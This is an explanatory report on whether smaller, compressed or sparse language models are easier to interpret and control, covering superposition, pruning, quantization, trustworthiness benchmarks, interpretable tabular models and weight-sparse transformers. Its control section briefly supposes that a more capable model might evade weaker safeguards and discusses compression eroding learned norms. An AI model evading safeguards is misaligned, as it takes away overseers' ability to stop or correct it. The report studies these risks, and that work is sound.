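File sizes in the table are for Llama-3.1-8B, which is 15 GB uncompressed. The compression percentages come from UniComp and span both of its main models. The first row draws on Li and Epoch AI.

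| Method | Size reduction | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small model | Any | Skills: benchmark scores equal to the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier | About 16 points of fact recall for each tenfold cut |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 43% (to 8.5 GB) | 97 to 100% of knowledge | 3 to 12% of reasoning; about a third of the fairness score |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 64% (to 5.4 GB) | 99 to 100% of knowledge | 1 to 19% of reasoning; up to 16% of the safety score |
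| Pruning half the weights freely | None on disk | 84 to 93% of knowledge | 21 to 60% of reasoning |
| Pruning in the 2:4 pattern | None on disk in this test, but about 1.7 times the speed | 61 to 85% of knowledge | 49 to 70% of reasoning |
| Distillation to about 4 billion parameters | 43% (to 8.5 GB) | 92 to 95% of knowledge | 39 to 53% of reasoning; long and costly training |

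## Are smaller models easier to understand and to control?

A smaller model has fewer parts to inspect, but experiments have mostly found that the parts of smaller or pruned networks are no easier to interpret. Giving a network fewer neurons can even make each neuron harder to interpret. Small models are, however, cheaper to test and can do less damage when they fail.

### Three concepts in two neurons

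A neuron in these networks computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before it. A layer's width is its number of neurons. If a layer had one neuron for each concept, a person could read it by looking at which neurons were active. Because of superposition, a concept in a language model usually corresponds instead to a direction, which is a pattern of activations across several neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks on artificial data to find out when a layer ends up with more directions than neurons.

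A network could use two neurons to represent three concepts, such as dogs, chess and taxes. The two activations are coordinates on a plane, and each concept has an arrow of length 1 from the origin, with the arrows 120° apart. The arrows are (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for chess and (−0.5, −0.87) for taxes. To read a concept, the network multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of the concept's arrow and adds the two products.

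If a text mentions only dogs, the activations are 1 and 0, so the reading is 1 for dogs and −0.5 each for chess and taxes. The network then sets negative numbers to zero (an operation called ReLU), which removes both false readings. If a text mentions dogs and chess, their arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each of them is only 0.5. If it mentions all three concepts, the arrows cancel and all three readings are 0.

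| Text mentions | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dogs reads | Chess reads | Taxes reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dogs and chess | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overlap is worthwhile when the concepts rarely occur together. Suppose each concept appears independently in a share p of texts, and the error is the squared gap between each reading and its true value, summed over the three concepts. Overlapping all three gives an average error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. A network that gives dogs and chess a neuron each and doesn't represent taxes has an average error of p, because it is wrong by 1 whenever taxes come up. Overlapping makes the error about 66 times smaller if each concept appears in 1% of texts, but slightly larger if each appears in half.

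Trained networks show the same trade-off. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five concepts of varying importance with two neurons. When the concepts were always present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

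The overlap makes single neurons hard to interpret. In the example, neuron 1 responds to all three concepts and neuron 2 to both chess and taxes, so neither represents a single concept. A third neuron would allow one neuron per concept. The narrower a network is, the more its loss depends on concepts sharing neurons.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, show how the overlap changes with width. If n arrows of length 1 share a layer of width m, and n is at least m, some pair of them must overlap by at least

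√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For three arrows and two neurons this gives 0.5, so no arrangement has less overlap than the one at 120°. When n is much larger than m, the square of this overlap is close to 1/m, so halving a layer's width about doubles the interference between concepts. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they examined. These models have to represent more than 50,000 tokens and many other concepts in at most a few thousand dimensions. Concepts therefore overlap in large models too, but any two of them interfere less.

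A small model may also lack some concepts, like the toy network that dropped three of its five, which leaves fewer to find. We can't tell from the geometry which effect is larger. It is also hard to tell superposition from other causes of unreadable neurons. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a neuron can respond to several concepts whose arrows don't overlap, if the arrows don't line up with individual neurons. In a trained network, unlike a toy one, researchers usually don't know the true list of concepts and have to estimate it.

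### Readability measured against size

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) reports the most direct test in language models. The researchers trained 35 five-layer models on short children's stories, varying the width of the layers and the number of neurons that could be active at once. To score how interpretable a neuron was, they had GPT-4o-mini describe it from the passages that activated it most. GPT-4o-mini then used only that description to sort 20 new passages, ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't, so guessing would score 50% on average.

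In ordinary models, the average score over 100 neurons was 56.5% with 256 neurons per layer, 60.5% with 1,024 and 66.7% with 8,192. The margins of error are about five points either way, so the first increase could be chance, but the widest model does seem more readable than the narrowest, though still not very readable. Adding a constraint designed for readability, which allowed only eight neurons per layer to be active at once, raised the widest model's score to 86.6%, about twice the gain from increasing the width from 256 to 8,192.

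Korznikov and colleagues also compressed a readable layer of 8,192 neurons from the constrained model by training an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate it. Each neuron in the narrow layer drew 80% of its activity from about 150 neurons in the wide one. One neuron in the narrow layer responded to "own" before parts of the body, "they" before verbs, and "upon" before expressions of time.

If each neuron in the wide layer stands for one concept, a full description of that layer has 8,192 entries. The narrow layer has an eighth as many neurons, but each needs roughly 150 entries, so its description would have about 150,000 entries and be about 19 times as long. The narrow layer also lacked the limit on active neurons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, but ordinary small models lack that limit too.

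An earlier study of image models, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), found that larger networks were no easier to understand than smaller ones, even though they have more units available for separate concepts. The researchers tested nine models with between 6.8 and 89 million parameters. They showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Across more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people, accuracy was around 80%, with little difference between models. It fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme images. Accuracy was lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model in the comparison.

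A follow-up, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel), replaced the people with a program that compares images. The program's ranking of the models closely matched the human one, and it scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less readable units. Small models are usually less accurate, so this result weakly supports the idea that they are easier to understand. The support is weak because the 835 models differ in design and training as well as size, their average readability scores all lie between about 0.80 and 0.91, and the 2023 experiment found no effect of size.

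### Does pruning make a network simpler?

Pruning a model could make it easier to understand, by removing superfluous weights that hide a simpler mechanism, or harder, by making the remaining weights serve several functions at once. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested both possibilities on ResNet-50, an image classifier. They pruned the network a fifth at a time, retrained it, and counted at each stage how many of 2,048 units reliably picked out a labelled concept, such as a type of object or scene. Pruning neither increased nor reduced the number of these units until about 17% of the weights remained. After that, the number declined together with accuracy.

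Frankle and Bau removed connections but kept every neuron, so the network had as many neurons to represent concepts as before. They note that removing whole neurons might give a different result. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024), a later experiment on GoogLeNet, found that the effects of pruning varied with the strategy used. It also found that its readability score could be meaningless for a network with low accuracy.

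A network's decisions are a better test than its single units, because a decision involves many units working together. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned the image model DeiT-III by 70% and by 90% and extracted circuits for 100 kinds of object. A circuit is a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about one kind of object, such as an American alligator, when every other node is fixed at its average output. In the unpruned model, a circuit contained 15% of the 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000.

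At 70% and 90% pruning, the models' circuits contained roughly a third and a ninth as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. The circuits grew slightly when measured in nodes, by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. Yet the remaining weights formed much more distinct groups, and Zhang's measure of this doubled at 70% pruning and nearly quadrupled at 90%. An engineer who looked only at the connections would conclude that the model had become simpler, although its decisions depended on at least as many nodes. Zhang contrasts this with language models trained with sparse weights from the start, which do have much smaller circuits.

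Ordinary neurons may also be more useful than the theory of superposition suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a language model made verbs agree with their subjects. In a task that required finding a city's state and then that state's capital, small sets of neurons corresponded to individual steps, and changing their activations changed the answer. These tasks are narrow, but the method did not require special training or a smaller model. If it extends to more complex behaviour, there is less reason to give up capability by using a smaller model.

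### How small models score on trustworthiness

People can also judge a model by its behaviour, without looking inside. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared small language models (SLMs) trained from scratch with compressed versions of larger ones. They measured ethics (judging whether actions are right), privacy (handling personal information), robustness (coping with altered or unfamiliar inputs) and fairness (avoiding stereotypes and disparagement). They asked whether pruned and quantized models are trustworthy, whether compressed models do better than models trained small, and whether distillation helps.

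Pruning lowered the overall score in all 18 cases that Lin and colleagues tested, across models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Quantization to 4 bits did much less harm, lowering the score by less than two points in every model with 1.5 billion or more parameters, although one method lowered it by more than four points in a model with half a billion.

Four models trained at a small size, with at most about half a billion parameters, scored between 45% and 52% overall on trustworthiness. Qwen2.5-1.5B, compressed by quantizing it to 4 bits, costs about as much to run and scored 63 to 64%. Lin and colleagues conclude that compressed larger models are more trustworthy on every dimension, but in their own results the smallest of the four, SmolLM2-360M, scored 49% on privacy and the quantized Qwen about 40%. The quantized model's overall advantage also comes mainly from having three times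 as many parameters rather than from compression, since the uncompressed Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 65%.

Distilling a 3-billion-parameter Qwen from a 7-billion-parameter one raised the smaller model's overall score from 54.9% to 56.5%, with gains on all four dimensions. Lin and colleagues don't compare the distilled model with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without a teacher, so the extra training may explain part of the gain.

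Their scores for uncompressed models also allow a comparison by size, which the overall averages partly hide.

| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 66 | 28 | 62 | 49 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 78 | 41 | 69 | 72 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 80 | 40 | 69 | 30 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 84 | 42 | 67 | 28 | 55 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 74 | 60 | 59 | 71 | 66 |
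| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 83 | 60 | 66 | 43 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 81 | 49 | 72 | 36 | 60 |

The small Llama model has the highest overall trustworthiness score in its family, largely because the larger models do far worse on fairness. But the fairness score is questionable. When Lin and colleagues pruned the 8-billion-parameter Llama with one of the harsher methods, its fairness score doubled from 36% to 72%, while its robustness fell by a third and its ethics score fell by more than 20 points. This damage is unlikely to have made the model twice as fair. A model that responds less to the details of a question may show fewer consistent preferences of any kind.

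Excluding fairness, the Qwen average rises from 52% at half a billion parameters to 63% at 1.5 billion, then only to 64% at 7 billion. Very small models are clearly worse on these tests, but size matters much less beyond one or two billion parameters. Robustness is the dimension most closely related to control, because people can't predict a model whose answers change with irrelevant details of the input. It improves with size in both families at first, then levels off in Qwen.

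The benchmark doesn't cover refusals of harmful requests, which UniComp's safety score includes and which retained performance did little to predict there.

### Losing the answer "unknown"

Developers train models to withhold judgement when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. This is a norm in the sense used here, and compression can weaken it. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested this with 12,148 questions about age, gender, race, religion and social class, asking each one five times. The right answer is always "unknown", and one of the two wrong answers fits a stereotype. For example, a question might mention an older and a younger colleague and then ask which of them struggled with the new software.

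Averaged over three models, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76% at 16 bits to 63% at 3 bits, and the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24%. To see where the change came from, they counted how many of the questions on which the original model had never given the stereotyped answer got it at least once from the quantized model. Rath and Maliakkal made the same count in their pruning study, discussed earlier, which used the Wanda method to choose which weights to remove. The table gives the percentages, with a dash for models that were not tested.

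| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Half the weights pruned | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | 0.5 | 3.4 | 21.1 | 7.9 | 47.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9 | 5.6 | 17.7 | 41.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-9b | – | – | – | 1.3 | 58.8 |

These counts exaggerate the shift, because a question that starts with no stereotyped answers can only change by gaining them. Among questions that started with mostly stereotyped answers, the stereotyped share fell from 96% to 71% at 3 bits. Compression disturbed both kinds of learned answer, but many more questions started out unbiased, so the average still moved towards stereotypes.

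Some of the pruning results also suggest a broken model more than a prejudiced one. With 70% of its weights pruned, Gemma gave the stereotyped answer 33% of the time and "unknown" 34% of the time, which is what random guessing among three options would produce. Its perplexity had risen more than sevenfold, so nobody would have used it. Mistral with half its weights pruned is more worrying, because its perplexity barely rose while its share of stereotyped answers went from 28% to 52%, well above chance. At the same level of pruning, the stereotyped share in Gemma and Phi hardly changed. The danger therefore depends on the model, and perplexity, the usual quality check, doesn't reveal which models are affected.

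Size doesn't explain the pattern either. Phi, the smallest model, degraded most at 3 bits, but Rath and Maliakkal warn that it also differs from the others in design. When they pruned half the weights, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral did far worse than Phi.

Lin and colleagues found almost no damage from 3-bit quantization, which seems to contradict Rath and Maliakkal's result. Two differences between the studies could explain this. Lin and colleagues used GPTQ, which corrects for rounding errors, while Rath and Maliakkal used the quantization built into software for Apple computers. Lin and colleagues also report averages, which can hide changed answers, as the counts of flips showed.

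### Doing less damage when things go wrong

People who favour small models can accept all of this and still argue that a weaker model does less harm when it fails. A model that can't plan a long attack on a computer network won't carry one out, regardless of its norms or how well anyone understands it.

A less reliable model can be safer to run if its failures do less damage. Suppose a large model fails badly once in 1,000 tasks and does 100 units of damage each time, while a small model fails ten times as often but does 1 unit of damage each time. The expected damage per task is 0.1 units for the large model and 0.01 units for the small one. If the large model's worst failure is irreversible, the case for the small model is stronger than these averages suggest.

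But a model that can do only limited damage isn't necessarily easier to control. The operators of the small model in this example can't predict its failures any better than before, and they have ten times as many to deal with. They are safer because the model is less capable. The distinction matters because the limit on damage can disappear while the model stays the same size.

The safety advantage of a small model can disappear because damage depends on what a model is connected to. A small model with authority to make payments can send as much money to the wrong account as a large one. Small models are also cheap to run, and a million copies with the same flaw can do more harm in total than one capable model. Some harms, such as sorting job applications by stereotype, require very little capability.

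A limit on model size also permits more capability every year, because small models keep catching up with earlier large ones. A developer who relies on a model's weakness for safety would have to keep measuring what small models can do, instead of counting their parameters.

### What small size does for control

Of the four abilities that make up control, prediction benefits most clearly from small size, because each test takes less computation. A model with a tenth of the parameters takes roughly a tenth of the computation per token, so a developer can run about ten times as many tests with the same computation. If a developer runs n randomly chosen tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 10,000 tests the bound is 0.03%, and with 100,000 it is 0.003%. Developers can benefit from this without understanding the model, but the tests must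 resemble real use, and they don't help with situations they left out.

An operator's ability to stop a model depends mainly on the equipment around it. The operator can cut the power to a large model as easily as to a small one, although a more capable model might be better at evading weaker safeguards.

A small model costs less to retrain after a fault, but steering or correcting a narrow network by changing it directly is more likely to affect other concepts, as the two-neuron example shows. If engineers trace a fault to the concept of dogs and erase it by holding neuron 1 at zero, a text about chess then produces the activations 0 and 0.87, and the reading for chess falls from 1 to 0.75.

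Erasing one concept from a layer weakens another by the squared overlap between the arrows that represent them. In a wide layer with many concepts, this is about 1/m for a typical pair, where m is the number of neurons in the layer. Erasing one concept from a layer of 1,000 neurons therefore weakens each unrelated concept by about 0.1%, and erasing 100 weakens each by about 10%. In a layer of 4,000 neurons, erasing 100 would weaken each by about 2.5%. Real concepts are not spread this evenly, and closely related ones lose more, but having more neurons still lets engineers remove one concept with less effect on the rest.

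## Are interpretable models less accurate on ordinary prediction tasks?

Before large language models existed, researchers argued about whether interpretability reduces accuracy in models that score loan applications, predict illness or classify images. Much of this work uses tables with a row for each person or house and a column for each measurement. In recent comparisons on such data, the best interpretable models scored within about two points of opaque ones on overall measures of accuracy, though the gap can be wider on measures closer to how people use the model.

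### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

A black box is a model whose workings people can't follow because they are too complicated or its owner keeps them secret. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) describes a woman whose credit limit on Apple's card was a twentieth of her husband's. When she complained, the company reportedly told her, "It's just the algorithm."

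People often try to explain a black box by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that an imperfect imitation misdescribes some of the black box's decisions, one in ten if the two models agree 90% of the time. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it and discard the black box.

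A model built to explain another model can match its predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. US courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the score, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses race can make similar predictions to one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

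Rudin's dilemma applies to explanations meant to stand in for the entire model. A partial statement, such as "a higher income never lowers this score", can be exactly true of a black box without reproducing it. Rudin replies that partial explanations often leave out too much. A heat map of the parts of an image that a classifier uses can be almost identical for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so it doesn't explain why the classifier chose one of them.

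Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how well common explanation methods capture a black-box model's behavior. They turned each explanation into a set of curves, one per input, and compared the sums of these curves with the model's outputs on new cases from 13 real data sets. SHAP, which credits each input with a share of each prediction, captured about 80% of the variation in those outputs. LIME, which fits a small linear model around single cases, captured 54%. SHAP's shares add up exactly for the case they explain, so the roughly 20% it missed comes from applying them to other cases.

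Rudin also claims that in many high-stakes tasks an interpretable model does as well as a black box. Her best-known example is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

These rules have error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, nearly three quarters of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

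However, the comparison is weak evidence about complex machine learning. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. Keeping it secret did not make it more accurate, but a more complex model might still have done better. A 2018 contest on predicting credit default is better evidence. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, yet interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes, and one that Rudin helped to design won a prize.

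### Why a simple model can match a complex one

Rudin's general reason for expecting accurate interpretable models is the Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. In the same way, many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as

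R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where F is the set of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's average error on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the best model is wrong in 20% of cases and the margin is one point, every model that is wrong in at most 21% belongs to the set.

When the set of almost equally accurate models is large and their predictions vary, some of them probably make nearly the same predictions as a simple function, such as a short list of rules. That function will then be almost as accurate. A simple accurate model is not guaranteed, since even a large set could consist entirely of complicated models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr's proof that a simpler model exists relies on assumptions about how well simple functions approximate complex ones.

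Random noise in the outcomes helps explain why there are often so many accurate models. Suppose that one model would be wrong in 5% of cases and another in 10% if outcomes were perfectly predictable. If chance reverses 30% of the outcomes, the measured error rates become 32% and 34%, and the gap shrinks from five points to two. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier data also lead practitioners to train models in ways that make the Rashomon set, the models with close to the best accuracy, a larger share of the models considered. It reports that this share is often large for tabular data in criminal justice, health care and lending.

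Analysts can easily check whether a search for an interpretable model is likely to succeed by running several standard methods. If all of them score about the same on new data, the Rashomon set (the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one) is probably large. Semenova, Rudin and Parr also tried increasingly complex models on 52 data sets. In every one, training error fell at first and then levelled off, so extra complexity eventually stops helping. But a model at that point may still be too complicated for a person to read.

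### The price of interpretability

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, use that phrase for the accuracy a developer gives up by restricting the choice of models. With H for all available models and H_C for the interpretable ones, as before, it is

price = (lowest loss in H_C) − (lowest loss in H)

Requiring an interpretable model doesn't reduce accuracy if at least one of the best models in H is interpretable. Suppose 80% of people over 60 develop an illness, 20% of younger people do, and nothing else in the data helps predict who will. A rule that predicts the illness for everyone over 60 and no one else is wrong in 20% of cases, and no other model can do better. More generally, if an interpretable model's accuracy is within θ of the best model's, requiring interpretability reduces accuracy by at most θ.

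The price also depends on how simple the model has to be. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With the penalty per rule (λ) set to 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but reports that very small models almost always lose some accuracy.

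These definitions assume fixed data, but in practice people can improve it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful inputs.

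A constraint can also supply knowledge that is missing from the data. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to find boundaries between sections of DNA. Trained on only 30% of the data, it was right 91.6% of the time. Building in correct logical rules raised its accuracy to 93.0%. With more training data, building in wrong rules lowered its accuracy from 94.4% to 92.4%. The network was still hard to interpret, so the experiment tells us more about the value of constraints than about interpretability.

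Interpretable models take more work to build. Finding the best short list of rules for making predictions is computationally hard, and an expert in each field has to decide what counts as interpretable there. Rudin argues that this work is worth doing for high-stakes decisions because using a flawed model would be worse.

### Additive models

A linear model gives each input one weight, so every additional missed payment must change an applicant's predicted risk by the same amount. A generalized additive model replaces the weights with curves:

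f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Here β₀ is a constant, x₁ to x_p are the inputs, and each curve depends on only one of them. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) describes a popular version, the explainable boosting machine, which builds its curves from many small decision trees. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model turns the total into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)).

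The table shows an invented model of loan default applied to two people who differ only in their missed payments.

| Part of the model | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Income of $30,000 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Debts equal to 45% of income | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Missed payments | +0.7 (two) | −0.3 (none) |
| Total | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Probability of default | 50% | 27% |

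The table is the model's entire calculation, so it shows exactly how the model reached its answer. Two missed payments add 0.7, whatever the applicant's income or debts.

That last property is also the model's main weakness. Suppose two drugs cancel each other's side effects, so that patients who take exactly one fall ill and patients who take both or neither stay well. An additive model has to give each drug a positive score to identify the patients who take only one, but then patients who take both get the highest score. If the four combinations are equally common, the best additive model is right 75% of the time, which is 25 percentage points less accurate than an unrestricted model that is always right. Adding a joint term for the two drugs removes this gap, and people can still read the term as a two-by-two table.

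### Concept bottlenecks and image models

A single pixel means nothing to a person, so curves for each pixel would not make an image model interpretable. The concept bottleneck model, introduced in 2020, solves this by predicting named concepts first. For a photograph of a bird, one part of the model estimates features such as beak shape and wing colour, and a second part predicts the species from those estimates alone. People have to label the concepts in the training images.

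Training can combine two losses:

total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

The task loss measures errors in predicting the species, and the concept loss measures how far the estimated features are from the human labels. If λ is zero, nothing in training makes the value labelled "beak shape" match the bird's beak. If λ is very large, the model matches the labels closely but may predict the species less accurately. A user who sees that the model got the beak shape wrong can correct that value, and the second part will then predict the species again.

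How much accuracy a model loses by predicting from named concepts depends on whether those concepts contain everything the task requires. If two bird species share every labelled feature and are equally common, a model that sees only those features can identify at most half of these birds correctly. If the two species make up 10% of the photographs, the model's overall accuracy is five percentage points lower than that of a model that can tell them apart.

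Rudin describes another design for images, a network that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It predicts the species from a weighted sum of these similarities. The early versions were about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from. A user can see which parts the network matched, but may find it harder to interpret the measure of similarity, which the network learns in training.

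### What direct comparisons found

Many comparisons use a measure called AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as someone who defaulted, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a model gives two defaulters scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three reliable borrowers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible defaulter-borrower pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83.

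*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared models on 40 data sets. Explainable boosting machines had the highest average AUC, at 0.919. LightGBM and XGBoost, two black-box models that combine many decision trees, both scored 0.917. On the 24 real-world data sets alone, LightGBM led with 0.909 and the other two scored 0.908. These differences are too small to matter for most purposes.

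Selbæk and Hammer found a larger gap. On their eight yes-or-no tasks, four kinds of black box averaged an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one. This means the additive model ranked 10.0% of yes-no pairs wrongly and the black boxes 8.3%. The best black box for each task presumably beat the black-box average, so the gap may be somewhat larger if only the best are counted. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions between inputs, which an additive model leaves out. Explainable boosting machines often include joint terms for some pairs of inputs, which could explain why they did better in the larger comparison, although the data sets also differ.

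Models that people can read at a glance lose more accuracy. The 40-data-set comparison also tested two compact designs with 14 to 28 times fewer parts to read than the most accurate models, and their average AUC was 0.6 to 1.4 points lower. Garouani and colleagues describe a 2011 comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which random forests, which average many decision trees, beat the best of the simple models by an average of less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. They call this penalty limited, but an AUC gap close to 0.1 would be several times larger than the gaps in the 2026 studies.

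The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of model. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared models on two public-policy tasks: predicting which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, and which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. It assumed that tutors or tax assessors could handle only a quarter of the cases. The table shows, for the best black box and the leading interpretable models, the share of all predictions that were correct and the share that were correct among the quarter of cases each model ranked highest.

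| Task | Model | All cases | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | XGBoost (black box) | 89% | 77% |
| Students | Logistic regression | 88% | 77% |
| Houses | XGBoost (black box) | 89% | 85% |
| Houses | Logistic regression | 88% | 75% |
| Houses | Decision tree | 86% | 78% |

The black box's overall accuracy is about one percentage point higher in both tasks. But always predicting that a house would sell for less than $645,000 would be right 75% of the time, so a model can score well on overall accuracy without being good at identifying expensive houses. In the top quarter, the black box leads the best interpretable model by seven percentage points. If assessors inspected 5,400 houses, they would correctly choose about 380 more by using the black box.

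Bell and colleagues nevertheless found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, largely because people understood the black boxes about as well as the interpretable models. They didn't test an additive model, which might have narrowed the accuracy gap on the housing data. The result on the student data is also uncertain, because two of the inputs contained information from the year the models had to predict. This made the task easier for every model and may have hidden a difference between them.

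### Why these results do not carry over to language

Rudin makes her claim mainly about structured data with "naturally meaningful features". People already understand columns such as age or missed payments. A language model receives tokens whose meaning depends on the words around them, so a developer who wants it to work with named concepts has to create those concepts first.

Additive models handle such inputs badly. One that only counts words can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". In a review, "good" is usually favourable and "bad" unfavourable, but "not" reverses both, so the effect of one word depends on another, as with the two drugs. Joint terms work for a few pairs of columns in a table, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs and 125 trillion ordered triples, and the meaning of a sentence often depends on more than three words.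 A language model also has to give a probability for every possible next token, whereas a loan model gives only one number.

The Rashomon argument is weaker for language as well. It relies on simple models being about as accurate as complex ones, as they often are on loan or arrest data. Language models trained on similar text keep improving as they get larger, so the most accurate ones are unlikely to be simple. A large interpretable language model might still match them, but tests on tables of data don't show how accurate it would be.

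## What does it cost to set most of a language model's weights to zero?

A developer can limit how many connections a language model has by setting most of its weights to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models in which up to 999 of every 1,000 weights are exactly zero. For a few simple tasks, they could trace the model's computation down to single connections. However, such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary one of similar capability.

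A transformer, the design behind most language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates the list layer by layer. Each place in the list is called a channel. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers, which contain the neurons, process each token separately. In an ordinary (dense) model, every neuron reads from and writes to all the channels. In a weight-sparse model, each neuron connects to only a few channels, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many channels or to pack many concepts into one neuron (superposition).

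### Removing weights during training

Instead of pruning a finished model, Gao and colleagues remove weights throughout training, so that the model has to learn its tasks with few connections. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Start with a transformer in which every weight can be nonzero. Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 channels.
2. Run some Python code through the model and adjust all the weights to reduce the loss, as in ordinary training.
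3. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed share of the weights, those furthest from zero, and set the rest to zero.
4. Repeat, reducing the share a little each time over the first half of training until it reaches its target. In the sparsest models the target is about 1 in 1,000.

A weight that the procedure has set to zero can become nonzero again. The next update still changes it, and the procedure keeps it if it is then further from zero than some weight that would otherwise have been kept. Training can therefore continue to improve the choice of which few connections the model keeps.

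Gao and colleagues trained the models on up to 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by OpenAI's GPT-4 models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. They also limited the activations, letting about one in four be nonzero at each point in the network. They left one table dense, which records how likely each token is to follow the one before it. People can read this table directly, and because of it the sparse weights don't need to store those pairs.

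### Finding the circuit for a task

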